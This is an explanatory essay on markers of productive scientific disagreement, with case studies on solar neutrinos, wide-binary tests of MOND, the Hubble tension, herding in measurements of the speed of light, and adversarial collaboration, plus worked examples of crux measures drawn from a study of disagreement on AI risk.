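The observatory obtained the decisive result in 2002. In *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, Ahmad, Allen and colleagues reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimeter per second and 5.09 million neutrinos of all types, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 million on the total. The solar models predicted a total of 5.05 million. The flux of muon and tau neutrinos was 3.41 million, 5.3 standard deviations above zero. If there were no such neutrinos, chance would produce so large a result less than once in ten million tries. McDonald, in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory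 Results*, called this "a clear answer to the 'Solar Neutrino Problem'". Davis had counted correctly and Bahcall's model of the Sun was sound. The mistake was in the standard theory of neutrinos, which held that they could not change type.

The dispute lasted 34 years and was productive, leading to several new kinds of detector, closer checks of the solar models and eventually a discovery about neutrinos. But in 1975 no available test could tell the rival predictions apart, because no one had a practical way to count the other types of solar neutrino. The lack of a test that year did not mean the dispute would stall. By the late 1980s physicists had a design for a detector that could count them, and each camp could say in advance what it should find.

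### Wide binary stars

Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the extra gravity to dark matter. Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead, in 1983, that gravity departs from Newton's law at very low accelerations, below about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters per second squared, or roughly a hundred-billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. His proposal is known as modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND).

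Wide binaries seem ideal for telling these views apart. They are pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, so their accelerations are about as low as those at the edge of a galaxy. Dark matter should not affect them noticeably. Saad and Ting (2025), in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries*, estimate that the dark matter within such an orbit has about 1/100,000 of the stars' mass. The pairs should therefore follow Newton's law at any separation if it is correct, whereas MOND predicts that the widest pairs move about 20% faster, after allowing for the pull of the rest of the Galaxy. Xavier Hernandez and colleagues proposed the statistical test in 2012, and the European satellite Gaia later precisely measured the positions and motions of thousands of pairs.

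The teams have reached opposite results. Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, review the earlier studies. In 2023 Kyu-Hyun Chae reported a departure from Newton at 10 standard deviations. In 2024 Indranil Banik and colleagues, also using Gaia data, excluded MOND at 16. More careful work in 2026 did not bring the two sides closer:

- In January Chae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration*, studied 36 pairs with accurate velocities in three dimensions. They found gravity about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law allows.
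- In February Cookson and colleagues found no sign of the 20% increase in 1,421 pairs. Newton's law was about 550 times as likely as MOND given their data, and 1,500 times in their cleanest sample.
- In July Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, again found the anomaly, at more than 5 standard deviations.
- In October Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital Parameters for 65 Wide Binary Systems*, fitted Newtonian orbits to 65 of 70 pairs and found velocities within about 5% of Newton's prediction.

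Saad and Ting's own 57 pairs were in mild tension with MOND, at 1.5 or 2.5 standard deviations depending on the version of the theory.

The results conflict partly because an orbit takes about a million years, so astronomers see each pair at only one moment and have to compare many pairs statistically. A faint third star, a chance encounter between two unrelated stars or a poorly measured velocity can each make a pair seem to move faster than Newton's law allows, as MOND predicts. Every team therefore filters its sample, and even a modest change in the sample can reverse the result. When Cookson and colleagues extended theirs from 130 to 150 parsecs (about 490 light years), MOND became 12 times as likely as Newton. When they also removed stars that sometimes appear double in Gaia's observations, Newton became 88 times as likely as MOND. They attribute the reversal to hidden companions, which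 are harder to detect at greater distances. This is plausible, since the same filter also strengthened the Newtonian result within 130 parsecs.

Chae and Yoon object to a different filter, which removes pairs whose scaled velocity (their speed divided by that of a circular Newtonian orbit) is too uncertain. They applied the filter to simulated pairs that obey Newton's law. With typical velocity errors of 35 meters per second, it removed many of the widest pairs and made the remaining ones look too slow, so it could hide a real MOND signal. With errors of 20 meters per second, it had almost no effect. Cookson and colleagues write that nearly all pairs that pass their other filters also pass this one, which would make the objection less serious for their sample. Chae and Yoon add that this sample has only 61 pairs in the range where MOND should apply. In a sample with eight times as many, they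 find the anomaly at more than 3 standard deviations.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described this kind of difficulty in his study of the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but other laboratories built detectors that found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether the waves were strong enough to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress: scientists judge an experiment by whether it gives the correct result, but they need a good experiment to learn what the correct result is.

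Two of the 36 pairs in the January study move faster than the escape velocity that Newton's law gives for them. Without these two, the estimated strength of gravity falls from 1.6 to about 1.2 times Newton's value, less than two standard deviations above it. If Newton is right, the stars in each pair are not orbiting each other and neither pair belongs in the sample, but if MOND is right, both pairs may be true binaries and the best evidence for the theory. Pasquini and colleagues also had one of the pairs, HD 189739 and HD 189760, in their sample. They found no Newtonian orbit for it or for four other pairs, and they classify it as a likely disrupted binary. In *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026), Chae, Park and Yoon maintain that the 36 pairs cannot agree with Newton unless someone excludes such systems "by a prior choice".

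The 17-point checklist that Cookson and colleagues drew up to judge earlier work has a similar difficulty. The 11 studies they scored range from 0 to 14. They observe that claimed anomalies shrink as scores rise, which would be strong evidence if neutral scorers had chosen and applied the criteria. However, Banik's 2024 study has the highest score, and Banik helped write the checklist. Three studies scored 8, and Cookson and colleagues consider the one that favored Newton still valid but the two that reported anomalies invalid. They give specific reasons, such as the lack of a limit on scaled velocity, some of which would apply whatever a study had found. For example, even under MOND a true binary could hardly exceed a scaled velocity of 1.7, so their upper limit of 2.5 should not remove a real signal.

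The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that scientists can break the circle by calibration, which means testing an instrument on a signal they already understand. Collins answered that calibration assumes the known signal resembles the unknown one. Wide binaries allow fairly good calibration because both camps expect closer pairs to obey Newton's laws. Chae and Yoon use these closer pairs to estimate how many systems contain a hidden third star, then apply the estimate to the wide ones. This assumes hidden stars are about equally common at both separations, and Cookson and colleagues cite evidence that they are.

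Astronomers can also investigate a suspicious pair without assuming a law of gravity. Repeated velocity measurements and sharp images may reveal a third star, and Chae and colleagues call for more of both. Pasquini and colleagues found that another of their five exceptions belongs to a young group of stars, and that the two stars in the pair probably formed together and are now drifting apart. Disputes over computer code should be even easier to settle, because anyone with both programs could check the results. Chae, Park and Yoon say that Saad and Ting obtained a Newtonian result from Chae's 36 pairs by treating the size of each orbit as a free quantity. Chae, Park and Yoon say the anomaly hardly changed when they did the same, and they blame the difference on a coding error or on enlarged measurement errors.

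The wide binary dispute thus meets the marker's first two conditions, because the camps expect clearly different velocities and the instruments to measure them exist. It fails the third because the camps have not agreed on which pairs count. The dispute has still been productive in some respects. Saad and Ting measured relative velocities along the line of sight about 24 times as precisely as Gaia had, and Chae and colleagues imaged 390 pairs to look for hidden companions.

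New data alone may not end the dispute. CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), a press release from the French national research center, announces the satellite's fourth catalogue, based on 66 months of observations and published on 2 December 2026. The catalogue would provide a better test if the teams settled on their filters before analyzing it. They could also ask a third party to simulate some catalogues with Newtonian gravity and others with MOND, without telling the teams which is which, and see whose methods recover the right answer.

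### Disputes about method

In some disputes no observation would help, because the disagreement is not about the facts the field studies. Weinberger and Bradley give an example from epidemiology, where researchers disagree about consistency, the principle that if people actually receive a treatment, their outcome is the one they would have had if they received it. Researchers can dispute this apparent truism because a treatment can come in several versions. Lowering a patient's cholesterol, for instance, may mean lowering LDL, the kind that raises the risk of heart disease, or HDL, the kind that reduces it. The question "What would happen if this patient's cholesterol were lower?" therefore has no single answer.

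Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis call consistency an assumption, which may be false in a particular study. Judea Pearl calls it a theorem, because it follows from his definition of statements about what would happen. If a job-training course works less well for people who resent having to attend, Pearl would include the resentment in the causal model. The two sides need not disagree about what any trial would find. Weinberger and Bradley conclude that the dispute is about whether it is more fruitful for research to start from particular experiments or to start from an ideal model and treat practical difficulties as departures from it.

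This dispute offers no rival predictions, so an observer who looked only for those might mistake it for a stalemate. A dispute about method can still be productive if it leads one side to state an assumption it had overlooked or to design a better study. But the evidence may take years to accumulate, because researchers have to compare what each strategy produces. Weinberger and Bradley add that there may be no neutral framework for comparing the two positions and no principled way to compromise between them.

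The dispute over wide binaries is also partly about method, but simulations can answer its questions about filters, which they can't do for the question of whether epidemiologists should call consistency an assumption or a theorem. Researchers can simulate data with a known signal and check whether a filter hides it.

### Measuring a crux

Two camps can make different predictions about an event that is irrelevant to their main dispute. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on that dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two measures of how good a crux is, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The value of information is the average amount, over the possible answers, that one person's belief would change if they learned the answer. The value of discrimination is the average amount that the difference between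 two people's beliefs would change if both learned it.

A question can have no value of information even for someone who is unsure of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's public data archive, gives the example of "Eve", a participant who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks would cause a certain level of damage by 2030, but would have kept the 3% forecast even if they did. If someone else had put the chance of that damage at 60%, the two would have clearly disagreed, but the result could not have changed Eve's forecast of catastrophe.

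In this invented example, two camps disagree about a catastrophe. Camp A gives event E a 50% probability of happening in the next few years, and Camp B gives it 10%.

| | Camp A's credence in catastrophe | Camp B's credence in catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| If E happens | 30% | 1% | 29 points |
| If E does not happen | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

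Each camp's current credence is the average of its two possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks E is. For A this is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%, and for B it is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.1%.

The value of information is 10 percentage points for A, whose credence moves by 10 points either way. For B it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 points, but B's credence is already so close to zero that points are a misleading measure. Rosenberg and colleagues also express the value as a share of what a person would learn from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, which is standard in information theory and fits the shares in their examples, E gives A about 6% of that knowledge and B about 29%, so by this measure B has more to learn from E than A does.

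To find the value of discrimination, one subtracts the expected gap after the answer from the present gap. The two camps get different results because they disagree about how likely E is:

- By A's probabilities, the expected gap is 0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 10 = 19.5 points, so the answer would close 0.4 points on average.
- By B's probabilities, it is 0.1 × 29 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.9 points, so the answer would close 8 points.

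Neither camp expects its own credence to change on average, but each expects the other's to move closer to its own. B thinks E probably won't happen, and that A's credence will then fall to 10%. A thinks E may well happen, but that B's credence will rise to only 1% if it does.

Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a convergent crux if people expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if they expect to disagree more. In the example, both camps expect the gap to shrink on average, yet if E happens it grows from 19.9 to 29 points. Camps can therefore disagree about a prediction and still not move closer once they know the result. Among real cruxes, even the best convergent one in the institute's AI study would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

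Whether the camps have converged also depends on how the gap between them is measured. A's credence is 200 times B's before the answer is known and 30 times B's if E happens, so the gap shrinks as a ratio even though it grows in percentage points. A government comparing expected deaths would care about the difference in points, but someone studying how the camps respond to evidence should also look at the ratio, which shows that B made the larger revision relative to its starting point.

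The answer may be more useful to an outsider than to either camp. A gave E a probability of 50%, and B gave it 10%. An observer who trusts both camps equally beforehand should raise their credence that A has the better model of events from 50% to 83% if E happens, and lower it to 36% if E does not. This inference is only as strong as the connection between E and the main dispute, because a camp may forecast the next few years well and still be wrong about a catastrophe decades later.

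The experimenter's regress also shows up in these measures. Consider an astronomer who is 60% confident in MOND and thinks a rival team's filters would lead it to report a Newtonian result 90% of the time, whichever theory is true. A Newtonian result from that team would not change the astronomer's confidence. If both sides had agreed on the filters, the astronomer might expect a Newtonian result 90% of the time if Newton is right and only 10% of the time if MOND is. The same result would then reduce the astronomer's confidence in MOND to 14%.

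## Disagreement that narrows as evidence comes in

If two camps agree in advance on how to interpret a test, its result should usually bring their views closer together. A dispute has this marker when the camps' answers to the same question get closer over time.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the gap between the camps' median credences in a claim. If the medians are 70% and 30%, and five years later they are 60% and 40%, the gap has fallen from 40 points to 20. A few members with extreme views hardly affect a median, but the gap doesn't measure disagreement within each camp.

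The share of variance between camps takes this into account. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it divides exactly into a part between the camps and a part within them. For two camps of equal size, with means d points apart and a standard deviation of s within each, the formula is:

share between camps = (d/2)² ÷ ((d/2)² + s²)

If two equally large camps have means 40 points apart and a standard deviation of 10 within each camp, the share of variance that lies between the camps is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. The share falls to 50% if the means move to 20 points apart. It also falls to 50% if the means don't move but the standard deviation within each camp doubles to 20. In that case, an observer can predict less about a person's view from their camp, although the typical positions are no closer. If the gap and the standard deviation both halve, the share stays at 80% even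 though everyone has moved closer. An observer therefore needs both the share and the gap between the means.

### Why evidence should bring people together

Suppose A has a credence of 0.9 in a hypothesis and B has a credence of 0.1. They see five independent observations, and both accept that each is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each observation multiplies their odds by 3, so all five multiply them by 243. A's odds rise from 9:1 to 2,187:1, a credence of 0.9995. B's rise from 1:9 to 27:1, a credence of 0.964. The gap between their credences falls from 80 percentage points to less than 4.

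The ratio of A's odds to B's stays at 81 throughout, because each observation multiplies both by the same number. Their credences converge only because both approach 100%, and the gap between them can grow before it shrinks. If A had started at 10% and B at 0.1%, the same five observations would have taken them to 96% and 20%, widening the gap from 10 points to 77. Five more would narrow it to less than 2. A gap can therefore widen in the early years of a dispute even when both sides agree completely about what the evidence means.

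In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about two people who watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If each gives some probability to whatever the other considers possible, their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close, according to *Merging of Opinions*, QuantEcon's online lecture on the theorem. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, calls people who meet this condition "not too opinionated".

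The condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both consider any finite run of heads and tails possible, but each gives zero probability to the other's long-run frequency. After a million tosses they will still be forecasting 50% and 60%. If the first person instead allows a 1% chance that the other is right, the second can be sure that the first will eventually agree, though the first thinks this has only a 1% chance of happening. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary, so people who do not meet it have no general assurance of agreeing, however much evidence they share.

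The theorem also does not indicate how long the process takes. It applies to forecasts of observations, so people may come to make identical forecasts while still holding different theories. For example, supporters of the two explanations for the missing solar neutrinos could forecast the same low counts.

### When shared evidence drives people apart

Both people in the first example trusted the source of the observations. Now suppose that B thinks the source is misleading. It might be a laboratory that B believes announces successes most eagerly when its project is in trouble. A thinks an announcement has a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. B puts the chances at 40% and 60%, a ratio of 2/3. After one announcement, A's credence rises from 0.9 to 0.964 and B's falls from 0.1 to 0.069, so the gap grows from 80 points to almost 90.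 After five, it is more than 98 points, even though both have followed Bayes' rule. More announcements from the same laboratory would widen the gap further, but an audit that both trusted could narrow it.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out when people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

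Their general analysis assumes that two people agree on which factors matter and how those factors affect the evidence, and differ only in their initial credences. If everything they disagree about affects the evidence only through the disputed hypothesis, any result has the same likelihood ratio for both, so their credences must move in the same direction. Their credences can move in opposite directions only if something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white, affects the evidence by another route. In the wide binary dispute, the number of hidden third stars is such a factor.

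Meeting in the middle, with one side becoming less confident and the other more, also requires such an additional factor. When two people read the evidence alike, both move in the same direction, and the gap closes because one moves much further, as B did in the first example. An observer who waits for both camps to give ground would therefore miss this kind of narrowing.

Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to a well-known 1979 experiment, in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Supporters came away more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents less convinced. Ross later described such reactions as contrary to any imaginable strategy for how people should reason. But the reactions could have been rational if participants thought that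 researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with them. A supporter would then discount the unfavorable study as the product of expected bias, and give more weight to the favorable one because it was unexpected. An opponent would reason the same way in reverse. The analysis does not show that the participants actually reasoned this way. In a new experiment by Jern and colleagues, people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicted.

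This defense does not excuse all polarization. *Rational Polarization* points out that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, people's current opinion must match what they expect their future rational opinion to be. Someone who can predict that further reading will make them surer of what they already think breaks this rule, whatever they believe about the sources. So a camp is not polarizing rationally in this sense if its members grow more confident after a result and would also have done so after the opposite result. Camps that move apart because they distrust different instruments may be polarizing rationally, and they can address their disagreement by testing the instruments.

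Nielsen and Stewart conclude in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rational agents can polarize even when they share an endless, growing stream of evidence. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem because rational agents need not meet the theorem's condition.

### The Hubble constant

The farther away a distant galaxy is, the faster it recedes from us. The Hubble constant is the universe's present rate of expansion, in kilometers per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). If the constant is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at about 7,000 kilometers per second. Astronomers can measure the speeds precisely, so most of the difficulty has been in measuring the distances.

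The first estimates of the Hubble constant, in the 1920s, were around 500, which implied a universe younger than the Earth. By the late 1970s two camps had formed. Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann favored about 50, and Gérard de Vaucouleurs defended about 100. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (Chen and Wang, 2026) traces the difference to several choices, including how to correct for dust, which galaxies to use and how to calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period reveals their true brightness. Astronomers designed the Hubble Space Telescope's Key Project, led by Wendy Freedman, to resolve the dispute. It used Cepheids uniformly to calibrate several other methods, and in 2001 it reported 72, with an uncertainty of 8.

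Neither camp had been right. Cai and Wang (2026), in *The Hubble tension*, nevertheless call the debate "scientifically productive", because it exposed errors that had affected both sides. One was Malmquist bias, in which astronomers see only the brightest members of a distant population and so misjudge how bright the typical member is. The dispute also led to more reliable ways of measuring distance. The disagreement narrowed as methods improved, which is consistent with the marker.

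A new disagreement appeared in the 2010s. The European satellite Planck mapped the cosmic microwave background, radiation released when the universe was about 380,000 years old. Cosmologists fit their standard model to the pattern in this radiation and calculate that the universe should now be expanding at a rate of about 67. Astronomers who measure the expansion directly, using a "distance ladder", get about 73. They find the distances to nearby objects by geometry, use these to calibrate Cepheids, and use the Cepheids to calibrate exploding stars called type Ia supernovae. They then observe supernovae far enough away to give the expansion rate.

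*The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt so far to combine the direct measurements. The organizers invited about 40 specialists, including competing groups that use the same methods, to a workshop in Bern. Before calculating anything, the collaboration voted on which methods to include in its main result and committed to publishing whatever value came out. If a group declined to take part, the collaboration still used that group's published data. The result was 73.50 ± 0.81, and leaving out the Cepheids hardly changed it.

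The table shows the gap since the time of WMAP, Planck's American predecessor. The last column gives each gap divided by the combined uncertainty of the two values.

| Values compared | Distance ladder or network | Microwave background | Gap | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Planck | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 70.5 ± 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| With Planck's 2015 result | 73.24 ± 1.74 | 67.8 ± 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
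| 2022 | 73.04 ± 1.04 | 67.36 ± 0.54 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 73.50 ± 0.81 | 67.24 ± 0.35 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

The gap between rival values has shrunk from 50 in the late 1970s to about 6 now, but comparing those figures overstates the progress because they belong to different disputes. The older dispute was about the distances to galaxies, and the camps did converge on that question. The present one is about whether the standard model correctly connects the early universe to today's, and there the gap has grown slightly since 2015. It has also become more statistically significant, because both uncertainties have shrunk while the values barely moved.

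The gap has therefore become more certain without becoming narrower, so by this marker the present dispute looks like a stalemate. But it has been productive. When the difference was 2.8 standard deviations, bad luck and a modest error might have explained it. Now that it is 7.1, either the standard model is wrong or the measurements contain unrecognized errors, and astronomers have had to look for both. For example, they have used the James Webb Space Telescope to check whether crowding by neighboring stars had distorted the Cepheid measurements. A persistent gap was productive in the solar neutrino problem too, where it led to a discovery.

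The number of standard deviations between two results can still give a false sense of certainty. If errors followed the normal distribution, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, mostly from medicine and physics, and found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often. At the highest rate, they would occur about once in 17 comparisons. The usual reason is an error the researchers did not know about.

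Methods that share no steps with the ladder provide a better check. When a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar, its gravity can bend the quasar's light into several images. The light paths differ in length, so a flicker appears at a different time in each image, and astronomers can calculate distances from the delays. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 11 quasars and obtained 71.1, with an uncertainty of about 2.4, which is compatible with both 67 and 73. Combining this result with those from two other methods that avoid the ladder gives a value that disagrees with Planck by 2.7 standard deviations. This makes a fault in the ladder less likely to explain the whole gap, but does not rule one out.

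The direct measurements also disagree with one another. In 2025 Freedman's current team reported 70.4, with a total uncertainty of about 1.9, using red giant stars instead of Cepheids. These stars reach nearly the same maximum brightness before helium ignites inside them. *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (Li, Di Valentino and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis that traced the difference to the choice of supernovae. Using all 35 supernovae with distances measured from red giants gave a result between 72.1 and 73.3, while some smaller selections closely reproduced the lower values. The gap is small, and more supernovae should help to test this explanation.

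### Herding

The data challenge shows how much freedom an analyst has. Twenty-two participants measured the Hubble constant from public data on red giants, using the same software notebook and the same supernova data. They submitted 26 results, with a median of 77.1 and a standard deviation of 7.4, about 3.4 times the uncertainty they typically quoted. Many participants were trainees, so the figures don't estimate the error in published work. But if defensible choices can shift a result this far, an analyst who knows the expected answer may stop adjusting the analysis once it gives that answer.

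This seems to have happened with the speed of light. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, recounts how a team completing Albert Michelson's last experiment reported 299,774 kilometers per second in 1935, with an uncertainty of 6. Measurements by a different method in 1937, 1940 and 1941 came within 3 kilometers per second of that. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 17 higher than Birge's. Engineers who guided British bombers by radar during the war noticed systematic errors when they used the official speed of light, and most of these disappeared when they used a higher value. From 1947, more precise experiments confirmed that the earlier value was too low.

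Birge later pointed out that eight of the early results had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors implied, although they came from six investigators using four methods. He thought that an investigator with a result far from the accepted value searches for mistakes until the result comes close to it. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Observers can check for this by comparing the scatter of results with their stated errors. If several laboratories each claim an uncertainty of 10 but their results scatter by only 3, they have either overstated their errors or influenced one another.

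Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1986 that misplaced confidence is common in physics. Of 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7% were off by more than their 98% confidence intervals allowed, when only 2% should have been. In seven other sets of estimates, the share that missed ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Isaac notes that the recommended values of physical constants have often moved outside their earlier ranges even as the stated uncertainties shrank. A narrowing spread can therefore reflect growing confidence in a shared mistake.

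Blind analysis prevents researchers from stopping their analysis because they have reached the answer they expected. Birrer and colleagues hid their value for the Hubble constant from themselves while they chose their methods, revealed it on 23 September 2026 and published it without changes. If measurements made this way converge, herding towards a known value is a much less likely explanation.

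### Agreement that comes too early

Researchers may also converge too soon without any wish to conform. In a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007, simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round they use whichever method seems better, then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their contacts. A run of bad luck with the new method can lead everyone to drop it, and after that nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. This happens more often when all the scientists see each other's results than when each sees only those of two neighbors, because the misleading results then reach everyone. The sparsely connected community takes longer to agree but more often settles on the better method.

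Zollman later compared this with research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and interest in a bacterial cause largely disappeared until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are almost equally good and the community is small. On easier problems, sharing everything reduces accuracy only slightly and saves time.

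The disagreement in Zollman's model does narrow, since every scientist has sincerely changed their mind. An observer can recognize the problem only by looking at what the community is still testing. If nobody has used the losing approach for years, continued agreement provides no new evidence against it.

### Replacement instead of persuasion

A field can also come to agree because some of its members leave. Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), the evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas is weak. The paper tests a related claim about ordinary biomedical research.

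They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used the topics of each scientist's late-career papers to define 3,076 narrow subfields, then matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. They compared how publication changed in the two groups after the scientist's death, using the same date for the matched subfields. This design removes trends that affect both groups, such as the general growth of science.

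The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers relative to the matched subfields. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and within five years this rise had fully offset the decline. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and they drew on different literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their control of grants or journals to keep others out. They think the prospect of challenging such a person was enough to discourage outsiders.

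The study measured publications and grants, not beliefs, so it cannot show that the dead scientists were wrong or that the newcomers disagreed with them. It does show that a field can change direction without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers give a theory a 90% chance of being true and ten give it 10%. If five of the doubters retire and five believers replace them, the average rises from 50% to 70%, even though no one has been persuaded and the two camps are still 80 points apart.

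When a field's views change because newcomers replace their predecessors, the change may still reflect evidence, since the newcomers chose their views after seeing results their predecessors didn't have. But they may also have adopted a theory because they learned it from a textbook or needed a job in a laboratory that assumed it. To tell whether scientists changed their minds or were replaced, researchers have to survey the same people more than once. Repeated surveys on AI can't show this if they reach different people each time.

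## Engagement with opponents' strongest work

Opposing camps engage with each other when each can state the other's best argument in terms the other accepts, replies to that argument instead of a weaker one, and changes its own work in response, for example by adding a control or dropping a claim. A field can come to agree without this engagement because one camp retires. Longino's requirement of uptake is similar, but it applies to a whole community and does not single out the strongest criticism. In the dispute over wide binaries, Chae and Yoon engaged with their opponents when they applied the opponents' filter to simulated stars and worked out when it would hide a signal.

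Opponents can debate at length without engaging with each other's strongest work. Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, complained that critics commonly caricature the opposing position, refute its weakest argument and declare the whole position destroyed. By his count, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had been criticizing his work for 37 years. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) similarly complain in *Keep your enemies close* that behavioral scientists too often try "to score points" and leave contradictory claims unresolved for decades.

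Civility is also a poor guide to whether a disagreement is productive. Kahneman found his joint project with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig "sometimes quite unpleasant" because both wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, but it produced a result that neither had expected.

### Passing as an opponent

In a post on Econlib (2011), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test as a way to measure how well people understand their opponents. He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Noahpinion's *Against ideological Turing test* (2014) quotes the design. Caplan would pose as a liberal in a chat room with five liberal social science PhDs. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among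 five libertarians.

If the voters could not tell the six apart, the impostor would get about one sixth of the votes, so a share well above that would show that the impostor had failed. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would, because libertarians learn the mainstream view "as part of the curriculum" while Krugman would have to study theirs in his spare time. This advantage is also a weakness of the test, since members of a minority camp may do better because their training exposed them to the majority's views, not because they are more open-minded.

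A person could also pass the test by repeating an opponent's typical phrases without knowing the opponent's best argument. A better test for a scientific dispute would have each camp summarize the other's strongest argument in writing. Members of the other camp could then grade these summaries alongside some written by their own side, without knowing who wrote which. Even a perfect score would show only that a camp understands the argument, not that its research answers it.

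### Who cites whom

Citations show whether researchers acknowledge opposing work. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He mapped 242 papers and 675 citations between them. Four studies had data supporting the claim, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. The first four received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

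Raw citation counts favor older papers, which have had more time to be cited. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* corrects for this by also giving each paper's citations as a share of those it could have received. The 2003 article that started the debate over swimming pools and childhood asthma had 26 citations, and a 2011 article by Font-Ribera, which found no added risk, had 11. But the 2003 article received 76% of its possible citations and the 2011 article received 92%, so later researchers had not ignored the contrary evidence.

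Citation counts don't show why a work was cited. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, which traces citations between climate scientists and contrarians, notes that they can range from credit to "outright dismissal". Finding almost no citations to the other camp is fairly good evidence that engagement is missing, but when there are citations, someone has to read them to find out whether they address the opponents' best argument.

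### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration is the strongest form of engagement, because the opponents have to agree on what each side predicts and on how to test it. Kahneman traced his interest in it to a disagreement in the 1980s with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an apparent-motion effect. One of them would design an experiment, and the other would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict their own theory. When that result came, the other would find an explanation within minutes that saved the theory. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". A small change to a theory that would accommodate an unwelcome result is hard to think of before the experiment, but one can work backwards to it once the result is known.

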